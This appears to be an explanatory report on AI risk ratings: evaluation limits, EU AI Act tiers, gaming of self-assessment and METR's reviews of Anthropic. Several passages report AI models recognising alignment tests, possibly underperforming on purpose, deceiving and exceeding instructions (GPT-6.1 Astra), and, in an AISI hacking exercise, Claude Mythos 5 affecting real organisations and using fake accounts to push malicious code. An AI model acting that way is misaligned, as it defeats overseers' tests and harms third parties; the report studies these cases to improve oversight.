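Equal ratios on the scale also don't represent equal progress, so hours of human work behave partly like ranks when used to measure AI ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for developers than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

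### Models that recognise a test

Some tests measure what a model tends to do instead of what it can do. In an alignment evaluation, testers put the model in a situation where it could deceive someone or exceed its instructions, and record whether it does. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

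A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and even a model that believes it may behave the same way in real use. But when a model recognises a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it would behave outside the test.

The rule of three can show how much weaker. Suppose testers run 1,000 cases and see no bad behaviour. At face value, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. Now suppose they trust only the 4% of cases in which the model didn't raise the possibility of a test:

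3 ÷ 40 = 7.5%

The second limit is 25 times as high, although neither calculation includes any misbehaviour by the model. How much the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test determines which limit is closer to the truth.

Developers seldom publish estimates of how much a model's behavior changes when it believes it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema distinguishes awareness of being tested from "evaluation invariance", behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is in a test. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the choices.

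A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because someone may be watching, or take more risks because the scenario may not be real. In the second case, bad behaviour in the test would overstate the danger. AISI's 96% and Anthropic's 43% come from different tests and measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how often awareness is harmless.

Tests of ability are less exposed to this problem, because a model can't gain a skill by suspecting that it is being tested. A high score is still good evidence of ability if the model didn't cheat. However, a model could hide a dangerous ability by underperforming on purpose, so low scores are a concern. Bengio and colleagues warn that such abilities could go undetected before release, because models have become better at telling tests from real use.

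When METR evaluated GPT-5, it checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming. An AI review of the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that this was unlikely, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence that the scores weren't misleading. This is a reasonable response to the worry, but it relies on the written reasoning being informative. AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that help monitors catch an AI system misbehaving are weakening, so the same review may be less useful for a model from late 2026 than it was for GPT-5.

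### Harm that tests of the model can't show

A model can also do well on every test and still be part of a harmful product. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor and the rest from two smaller databases.

For each incident, the researchers recorded the harm to the child, any wider harm to other children or to society, and one main failure. Two team members classified the incidents independently, then settled their differences by discussion. The most common harms affected children's dignity, how others portrayed them, and their mental health. The main failure was more often misuse, weak governance or poor deployment than a defect in the model.

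Three of their cases show why a test of the model alone would have missed the danger:

- In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, students used an app to make fake nude images of girls at their school. The girls had never used the app, so checks on its users' age or safety settings could not have protected them.
- A 14-year-old died by suicide in 2024 after a relationship of several months with a chatbot character. No single message has to break a safety rule for a long series of conversations to end in harm, so a test that scores one answer at a time can miss it.
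- At a high school near Baltimore in 2025, a weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun. Armed police handcuffed the student.

The detector's error was an ordinary one. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm for 1 student in 100,000, which would be an excellent test score. A school that screens 1,000 students a day would average one false alarm every 100 school days, and 500 such schools would average five a day between them. The school's procedure, which is not part of the detector, determines whether a false alarm leads to a quick look in a bag or to armed police.

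Despite its title, the study contains no benchmark scores for the systems involved, so it can't show how many of them had passed safety tests. It counts news reports, and a journalist can spot a missing age check more easily than a flaw inside a model. Jiao and colleagues also call the finding about failures provisional. It rests on classifications with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, the lowest value that allows even tentative conclusions.

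That low agreement may matter less than it seems to. The researchers disagreed most about whether a failure was one of governance or context, and whether misuse was malicious or merely improper. All four labels describe failures outside the model.

The rule that each incident has only one main failure matters more. The researchers recorded the Almendralejo case as malicious use, although the app would make such images of anyone, including children. Another team could reasonably have blamed the app's design instead. The study is good evidence that harm to children often depends on things a model test leaves out, but weaker evidence about how often the model itself was at fault.

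### Trials with people

Developers can close part of this gap by testing the whole product in realistic conditions. A trial at a school could include the staff's response to a false alarm, and testers could score a companion chatbot over weeks of conversation instead of message by message.

The most direct way to test for dangerous abilities is an uplift study, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, then compare the results. Without random assignment, the most skilled people might choose to use the model, and the effect of their skill would be mistaken for the effect of the model. In studies of biological weapons risk, participants can do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills.

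Such trials need many participants. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task unaided and 20% complete it with a model's help. With 40 people in each group, about 4 would succeed unaided and 8 with the model, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about −5 to +25 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling in the success rate, researchers would need about 200 people in each group. A small trial that finds no clear effect is therefore poor evidence that the model is harmless.

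METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a recent pilot that concerns AI research instead of weapons. It is relevant to thresholds for automated research. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had the same job, to make a script that trains an AI model run faster, and eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour results of the Opus group after about 4.4 hours:

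8 ÷ 4.4 = 1.8 times as fast

Giving everyone the same task avoids a common distortion, since people with a better model may otherwise choose harder work and seem no faster. But both groups had AI help, so the figure is the gain from using the newer model instead of the older one, not the total effect of AI. It also covers only one task, whose result a computer can measure, and that is the kind of work models do best.

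A speed-up on one task doesn't carry over to research as a whole. Suppose work like this takes 40% of a team's time, and the newer model speeds up nothing else. The team as a whole then works faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 1.8) = 1.22

That is far short of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, although the result on the task itself comes close to it.

### Evidence from real work

METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its test tasks are much less messy than most paid work, and that AI does substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole than when it is checked automatically.

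In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark results with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. He looked at the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. At the OpenAI ratio, a model estimated to manage 33-hour tasks would manage tasks of about one hour. The estimates were extrapolated from other benchmark scores rather than measured by METR, which may explain some of the gap.

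A gap of that size is a good reason to doubt that a model could replace a company's researchers, who have to deal with whatever problems come up. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker can choose targets that suit the model and needs only some of the attempts to work.

Outsiders also need to see a company's internal evidence before they can use it to check a rating. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help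 other developers move faster.

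## Which harms do the tiers miss?

Assessors and testers mostly look for harms that someone has already thought of. To see how well expected harms match actual events, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (*The AI Model Risk Catalog*, 2025) collected 461,181 model cards, which are documents where developers describe their models, from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template blank. The remaining cards mentioned risks 37,401 times, often in text copied from another card.

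A language model sorted these mentions and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database by type. The team compared both sets with 967 risks that researchers had named in published frameworks.

| Type of harm | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
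| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Most of the developers' mentions concerned bias and toxic content (44%) or technical failures (37%). Both are reasonable worries, since they account for 27% and 24% of the incidents. But malicious use's share of the incidents was more than five times its share of the developers' mentions. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents.

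Developers have a partial excuse, because they can't know which customer will use a video model to impersonate a relative. The incident column is skewed towards newsworthy events, so it rarely includes slow harms such as a ten-year fall in pay in one occupation. Rao and colleagues therefore regard the researchers' attention to slow social harms as foresight rather than error. The comparison is good evidence of what developers overlook, at least in 2024, but it can't reveal harms that all three sources leave out.

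### Companion chatbots and the EU's list

AI companions, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, are chatbots designed for personal, emotionally engaging conversation. In a 2025 survey described in Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality*, 1,009 of 1,279 British teenagers (79%) had used one. According to Negreiro and Anaç's *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (2026), the EU has no specific law for AI companions, though more general laws may apply.

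Under the AI Act, a companion's tier depends on features that have little to do with companionship. One that reads emotions from a user's voice or face is high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list covers emotion recognition from biometric data. One that infers from typed messages that a user is lonely probably isn't, since text is not biometric data. A companion marketed as a treatment for depression would probably come under the rules for medical devices. The Act bans companions that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. A companion that does none of this only has to make clear that it is a machine.

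The consumer organisation BEUC argues that the bans already apply to AI companions because their design is manipulative, but its *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) also explains why a regulator might struggle to prove this. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't cover loneliness or grief, although lonely people are the most obvious customers for AI companions. The bans also require "significant harm", which leaves out less harmful manipulation.

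The European Commission considered companions in its first review of the bans and the high-risk list, which it completed in May 2026. It had missed a deadline of August 2025, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. For the review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials consulted member states, collected 547 responses from the public and sorted 3,791 incidents from the OECD's monitor. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30% needed closer study, and a third of those concerned areas on the high-risk list:

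3,791 × 0.3 × 1/3 ≈ 380 incidents

Many of these involved uses already on the list, such as scanning CVs. The Commission added no uses to it but marked several for monitoring, including AI companions, debt collection, tenant screening and political disinformation.

Article 7 of the Act lets the European Commission add a use to the high-risk list only if it falls within an area already on the list and poses a comparable risk. Cameras that detect traffic offences meet the first condition because they belong to law enforcement. The Commission decided that they fail the second, mainly because traffic offences have milder consequences than crimes.

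AI companions may not even meet the first condition. None of the eight areas obviously covers friendship or emotional support, so listing companions would probably require Parliament and the Council to create a new area. The Commission doesn't have to review the areas themselves until August 2028.

The European Commission and most of the member states it consulted wanted experience with the high-risk rules before changing the list of high-risk uses. Waiting makes sense for uses already on the list, but it makes less sense for AI companions. Their makers don't have to follow the high-risk rules, so enforcing those rules will produce little evidence about companions. The Commission also left software for independent study off the list, partly because it had found no incidents involving it. The lack of known incidents is weak evidence that the software is safe, because bad teaching by software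 rarely makes the news.

The best defence of the list is that the AI Act doesn't have to cover every harm, because other laws apply to AI too. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reported that the EU put ChatGPT under the stricter tier of its rules for digital services on 31 August 2026. Data protection and consumer law also apply to chatbots. Legislators can also act quickly. When the Commission's review found that the existing bans didn't cover AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, legislators were already working on the ninth ban, which became law on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But classmates of the girls in Almendralejo had used such an app in 2023, three years before the ban.

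On 17 September, the Commission proposed a separate law that would cover companion chatbots, the EU KIDS Act (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Providers of chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before launch and, except for the smallest companies, keep monitoring them. The same duties would apply to general chatbots, so a provider couldn't avoid them by calling its companion an assistant. If the proposal becomes law, it would fill much of the gap for a lonely 15-year-old but do nothing for a lonely adult.

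### Small harms that add up

A test that scores one answer at a time can miss dependency and other harms from long conversations. In Roeingh's example, an AI companion remembers that a child felt lonely yesterday, tells the child that it missed them, and promises to always be there. After several months, the child may have stopped confiding in anyone else.

Financial harm can add up across many people in the same way. Suppose the design of a companion app leads each of 2 million users to spend $6 a year more than they otherwise would:

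2,000,000 × $6 = $12 million a year

On the expert survey's severity scale, a loss becomes substantial at $1 million. Losses of $6 each can add up to well over that across many people, but nobody would report a $6 loss as an incident, so a scheme that grades incidents would never record them. A scheme that rates whole systems could include them if the assessor added them up. EU law leaves some room for counting combined losses, because its ban on manipulation also covers significant harm to a group of people.

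An effect repeated on the same person may not keep growing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this for political persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had American voters use it for everyday tasks for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

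The researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. The 95% interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on this question could be zero. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions showed a small shift.

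Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect was growing. Velez and colleagues also compared people by how many openings their earlier conversations had offered. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. The effect was about three times the overall figure among people who had an opening within a day of the final survey, but less than twice the overall figure among people who had one within a week. The influence may fade within days instead of building up, although the researchers chose these comparisons afterwards and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

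Much of the explanation is that people seldom gave the chatbot a chance to bring up the policy. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never came across the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. Users still rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to keep using it.

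The researchers chose a policy on which they expected opinions to move easily, and they paid people to use the chatbot, so covert persuasion might have less effect outside the experiment. But a determined company could achieve more by training a model to persuade or by giving it less restrained instructions.

The result is also weak evidence about AI companions, because the covert chatbot rarely got to deliver its message. A companion can be affectionate in every conversation, with a user who came back for that affection. Rating dependency requires separate evidence, such as a trial that follows users over several months.

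A small effect can still matter when it reaches many people. If the 1-point estimate is right, a chatbot like this used by 10 million voters would change about 100,000 votes on a similar proposal. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. The defence for ignoring gradual persuasion is that a regulator should have evidence of an effect before imposing costly duties, and here eight weeks of attempted persuasion had very little effect.

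### Many systems with the same fault

Ratings also miss harm that comes from several systems together. In the hypothetical CV-ranking tool, the error rate for applicants with certain disabilities is 1%. Suppose 4,000 such people each apply for 50 jobs a year, at 50 different employers. If every employer uses a different tool and the errors are independent, the result is:

4,000 × 50 × 0.01 = 2,000 wrongful rejections

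At the 39% chance already calculated for 50 applications, these rejections fall on about 1,600 people, most of whom lose one chance out of 50. Now suppose all 50 employers use the same tool, and it makes the same mistake every time it reads the same CV. There are still 2,000 wrongful rejections, but they all fall on 1% of the applicants:

4,000 × 0.01 = 40 people, each rejected wrongly by all 50 employers

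Those 40 people can't get an interview anywhere, and applying for more jobs won't help them. An assessor who examined any one employer's system would find a 1% error rate in both cases and rate it the same.

The AI Act puts hiring tools in its high-risk tier, so their suppliers will have to look for bias. Tenant screening poses a similar risk, but the Act's high-risk list doesn't clearly cover it, as respondents to the European Commission's consultation pointed out. If most landlords in a city used the same screening model, a family it wrongly scored as unreliable could be unable to rent a home there, even though each landlord's system might be in a low tier.

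The Commission's draft guidelines treat linked systems as one, as they do the modules of a split-up CV tool. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026), this includes AI agents that provide data to a decision-making system. If fifty employers independently buy the same product, their systems are not linked in this way, so each would still get a separate rating.

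A shared model has advantages too. A regulator that finds the fault can have one supplier correct it for all 50 employers. With 50 different tools, the regulator might have to find 50 faults. Real employers also differ in where they set the cut-off and how often a recruiter reads the rejected CVs, so rejection by all of them is less likely than in the example. A shared model is defensible if someone checks it closely. The EU's systemic risk category provides for such checks on the most advanced general-purpose models, but a small model that only ranks CVs or tenants would fall far outside it.

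### Changes after the rating

Even an accurate rating can go out of date. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to deal with its suppliers. At first the agent only drafts emails, 200 a day. One in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, such as another supplier's confidential prices, and staff catch 95% of the mistakes before they send anything:

200 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 = 0.01 a day, or one every 100 days

The drafts are good, so after a few months the company lets the agent send them without review:

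200 × 1/1,000 = 0.2 a day, or one every five days

Serious mistakes are now 20 times as frequent, although the model is the same. Then the company connects the agent to its payment system. A mistake that used to mean an embarrassing email could now send €20,000 to the wrong account. The agent also becomes a more attractive target for criminals, since anyone who can email the company can try to trick the agent into paying a false invoice.

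None of these steps changes what the agent is for. It still deals with suppliers, which is not a listed use under the AI Act, so its tier stays the same. The customer granted the extra access, and the supplier may not know about it. A rating of the underlying model wouldn't change either, because nobody retrained the model.

Developers can also change the model itself. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks. A rating based on an early version may therefore understate the potential harm of the version customers use a year later.

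Some changes, such as adding memory, could raise or lower the risk depending on the situation. Memory can make a companion chatbot seem more like a friend, which makes dependency more likely. The KIDS Act proposal would bar chatbots from reusing what a minor told them in earlier conversations unless this was necessary for safety. Roeingh explains the exception with the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening. If the chatbot no longer has access to that conversation the next day, it could miss the most important thing about the child.

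A scheme can't reassess a system after every update, because some products change weekly and most updates don't affect safety. Tying the tier to a system's purpose gives companies a stable classification, which still changes if a company uses its agent for a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants.

The AI Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, which could reveal that a risk had grown. The purchasing agent isn't classed as high-risk, so its supplier has no such duty, however many accounts customers let the agent control.

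## Who assigns the rating, and can it be gamed?

The supplier of that purchasing agent works out the agent's tier, and a higher tier would cost the supplier money. Most schemes also leave the rating to an organization with a stake in the result. Under the AI Act, providers decide whether their products match the high-risk list or qualify for an exemption. AI developers write the thresholds for their own models and judge whether a model has reached them. Canadian departments score systems they want to use. Incident trackers are the main exception, since their staff grade harm from other people's products.

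The argument that such ratings will tend to be too low has four premises:

1. A higher tier costs the provider money or time.
2. The provider assigns the tier, or supplies most of the evidence for it.
3. The rules leave room for more than one defensible answer.
4. A rating that is too low will probably go unnoticed, or will cost the provider less than it saves.

The first premise is strongest where companies race each other. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading AI company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. A low rating can be expensive too, if the product hurts someone who then sues. That threat may lead the supplier of a CV-ranking tool to rate it honestly. It is less effective when a product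 could cause a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

The second premise is false where legislators have already assigned the rating, as they did for hiring tools. The third is true of many borderline systems, such as the medical imaging tool whose rating five experts couldn't agree on.

Disagreement between assessors becomes more serious when the provider can choose among them. Suppose a system belongs in the high-risk tier, and any competent consultant has an 80% chance of saying so. A provider that asks one consultant gets the wrong answer 20% of the time. If it asks three, who work independently, the chance that at least one puts the system too low is:

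1 − 0.8³ = 49%

A provider that follows the most convenient opinion therefore underclassifies its system about half the time, although all three consultants were honest. Their random errors could raise or lower the rating, but the provider selects the ones that lower it.

### Risk hacking

Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" when a provider chooses whichever interpretation of risk suits it. The simplest way to do this is to choose which event's probability to report. The CV tool's supplier would rather report that the tool wrongly rejects 0.1% of applications than that it is practically certain to wrongly reject someone each year.

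Another way is to collect little data. Some statisticians, called frequentists, estimate a probability from how often an event has occurred, so on a strict version of this view an event that nobody has recorded has a probability of zero. Suppose the supplier has recruiters recheck 100 of the tool's decisions. With a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that they find no errors is:

0.999^100 = 90%

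The supplier could then report a harm rate of zero, and therefore zero risk. Checking fewer decisions makes this favorable result more likely, since the chance of finding no harm would fall to 5% if the supplier rechecked 3,000 decisions.

A regulator could reverse that incentive by asking for the highest rate compatible with the data. By the rule of three, finding no problems in 100 decisions gives an upper limit of about 3%, and finding none in 3,000 gives 0.1%, so the supplier that checked more would look safer. Gasiola and colleagues note that a deliberately low estimate also has a rationale, because it avoids unnecessary regulation. The AI Act doesn't specify which estimate to use.

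Gasiola and colleagues describe an opportunity to game the rating but give no example of a provider that has done so. Intent would be hard to prove because thorough measurement is expensive, especially for small companies. An outsider who sees that a provider checked 100 decisions can't tell whether it was gaming the rating or saving money.

### The AI Act's self-exemption

Providers have the most to gain from the exemption in Article 6(3), which takes listed systems with limited jobs out of the high-risk tier. How easily they can game it depends on how it is read, which is disputed. Gasiola and colleagues argue that a system's actual risk counts, but a provider could then rely on a low probability of harm estimated from very little data. The European Commission holds that only the system's job counts. That test is cruder but harder to game, because a provider would have to misdescribe the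 product, perhaps by calling a ranking "preparation", and anyone who tries the product can check the description.

The duties to document the reasoning and register the system still apply. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council kept a simplified version after the EU's data protection bodies objected. The firm also reads the Commission's draft guidelines as keeping the exemption narrow.

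Registration covers systems that are on the list and qualify for the exemption. But a provider that decides its product isn't on the list doesn't register it, so regulators have no entry to check.

The Act caps fines for breaking the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the cap is whichever is lower, and Paul, Weiss reports that the July 2026 amendments extended special consideration on penalties to somewhat larger firms. Suppose compliance would cost a supplier €200,000, and regulators examine 1 exempted system in 100. To deter a supplier that cares only about money, the fine would have to be at least:

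€200,000 ÷ 1/100 = €20 million

That is above the cap for any company with a turnover below about €667 million. If regulators examined 1 system in 20, a fine of €4 million would be enough as a deterrent. Few companies weigh the risk this precisely, and one that is caught also has to fix or withdraw its product, so the real deterrent is stronger than these figures suggest. But a regulator that rarely checks can't make up for it with large fines.

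A provider can be penalized for misclassifying a system only if it did so to avoid the high-risk duties. A provider with a consultant's written opinion can say that it read the law differently. Nobody yet knows how regulators will respond, because the duties for listed uses don't start until December 2027.

### METR's review of Anthropic

AI developers have more freedom than suppliers under the AI Act because they can rewrite their own policies. Anthropic has rated the risk from its models' misalignment three times in a year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put it at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic rated it "very low" in February 2026 and raised it to "low" in August, while acknowledging that the evidence could plausibly have supported the lower rating. That increase counts against the simple version of the argument that developers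 underclassify their own risks.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

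METR therefore accepted the rating but not much of the argument for it. This matters because limited capability is a temporary reason for a rating, so each more capable model needs a new assessment. The review came a little over three months after the report's cut-off date of 15 July, which is almost long enough for models' time horizons to double at the rate METR has measured.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

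Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions.

Anthropic had already conceded some of the same weaknesses in its August report, including that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and might recognise tests more often. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now have workspace and equipment in its offices. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company can't veto their conclusions. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive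 findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR had fuller access and disagreed about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's earlier figure of 1.97 was just short of the doubling that the threshold requires. When a result is that close to the threshold, whoever chooses between two reasonable estimates also chooses the tier. Five days after the review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but the announcement relied on forecasts, so it doesn't settle the dispute about July.

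Preparing for an outside assessor can improve the evidence before the assessor has judged anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Its staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, they found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other cases as severe. The first search shows no sign of gaming, but it was quick and incomplete, and a company working alone might not have discovered that.

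### The model OpenAI held back

A company's own assessment can also go against its commercial interest. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). People had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

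The first two premises of the underclassification argument were true here, and OpenAI still failed its own model, so the incentive to rate low doesn't decide every case. We can't tell from this case how often it does. OpenAI already had a new flagship to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Holding back a model would cost far more if a competitor were ahead and no replacement were close. The public also hears about models that a company holds back, but seldom about ones that it passed too leniently.

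Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the company's record by listing sacrifices it has made, including strict biological filters and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. Critics point out that in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause. Amodei says the company needed the flexibility. Both sides can be right, since a company can drop a commitment it made voluntarily.

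Separating roles inside a company helps a little. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, signatories must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) links this split to good practice in other safety-critical industries. Splitting the roles can stop the manager who wants to launch a model from being the only person who vouches for it, but anyone else who vouches for it still works for the same company.

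### Choosing another assessor

| Assessor | Expertise | Access | Independence | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Usually the best | Complete | None | Provider |
| Auditor that the provider chooses and pays | Varies | Whatever the provider allows | Weak | Provider |
| Regulator | Often scarce | Backed by law | Strong | Taxpayers, or companies through fees |
| Public institute | Strong in a few countries | Often by agreement | Strong | Taxpayers |

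METR doesn't fit neatly into any row, because it is a non-profit that works inside a company by invitation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, isn't independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Under the stricter rules for financial auditors, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't make its supervisors leave.

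METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are good evidence that these ties don't prevent criticism. They are weaker evidence that METR could stop a launch, because METR accepted in both reviews that the overall risk was low.

Economists have tested whether payment distorts audits in another field, industrial pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors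 were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories cut their pollution.

The parallel with AI is close because the audits were private and the factories bore high costs for failing. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. Repeat measurements also require something that can be checked again. An inspector can put a second probe in a chimney, and a second team of recruiters can recheck the CV tool's rejections. Misalignment can't be measured this way, so a second reviewer can only go through the same uncertain evidence again. The Gujarat design would therefore suit hiring or lending software much better than the most advanced models.

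Public institutes have begun to test those models. On 4 August 2026, Britain's AISI reported on a hacking exercise in which it told Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

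Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from the models detecting that they were being tested. Only better training would justify a lower risk rating, and a company that assessed its models without outside testers could publish whichever explanation it preferred.

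AISI's test was unsafe even though AISI is independent. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did for such tests until it changed the rule. An institute may also be unable to act on the findings it publishes. A regulator can order a product off the market, but several EU member states were slow to set up their enforcement authorities, which will need the same specialists that AI companies are hiring.

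One outside assessor can also make companies' ratings easier to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Participation was voluntary, so a company with more to hide could have declined.

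## What would a comprehensive system need?

An independent assessor can remove a company's bias from a rating, but still has to use the tiers that the scheme provides. If a scheme ignores how many people a system affects, as the EU's list does, the assessor has to ignore that number too. Several groups have therefore proposed new ways to define the tiers.

### Tiers based on expected harm

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss risk tiers for advanced AI. The resulting memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), proposes basing the tiers on expected harm. Developers would estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and each tier would set limits on the combination of the two. For example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm or a 1% chance of a serious one might be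 acceptable, while a 95% chance of an insignificant harm or a 5% chance of a serious one might not.

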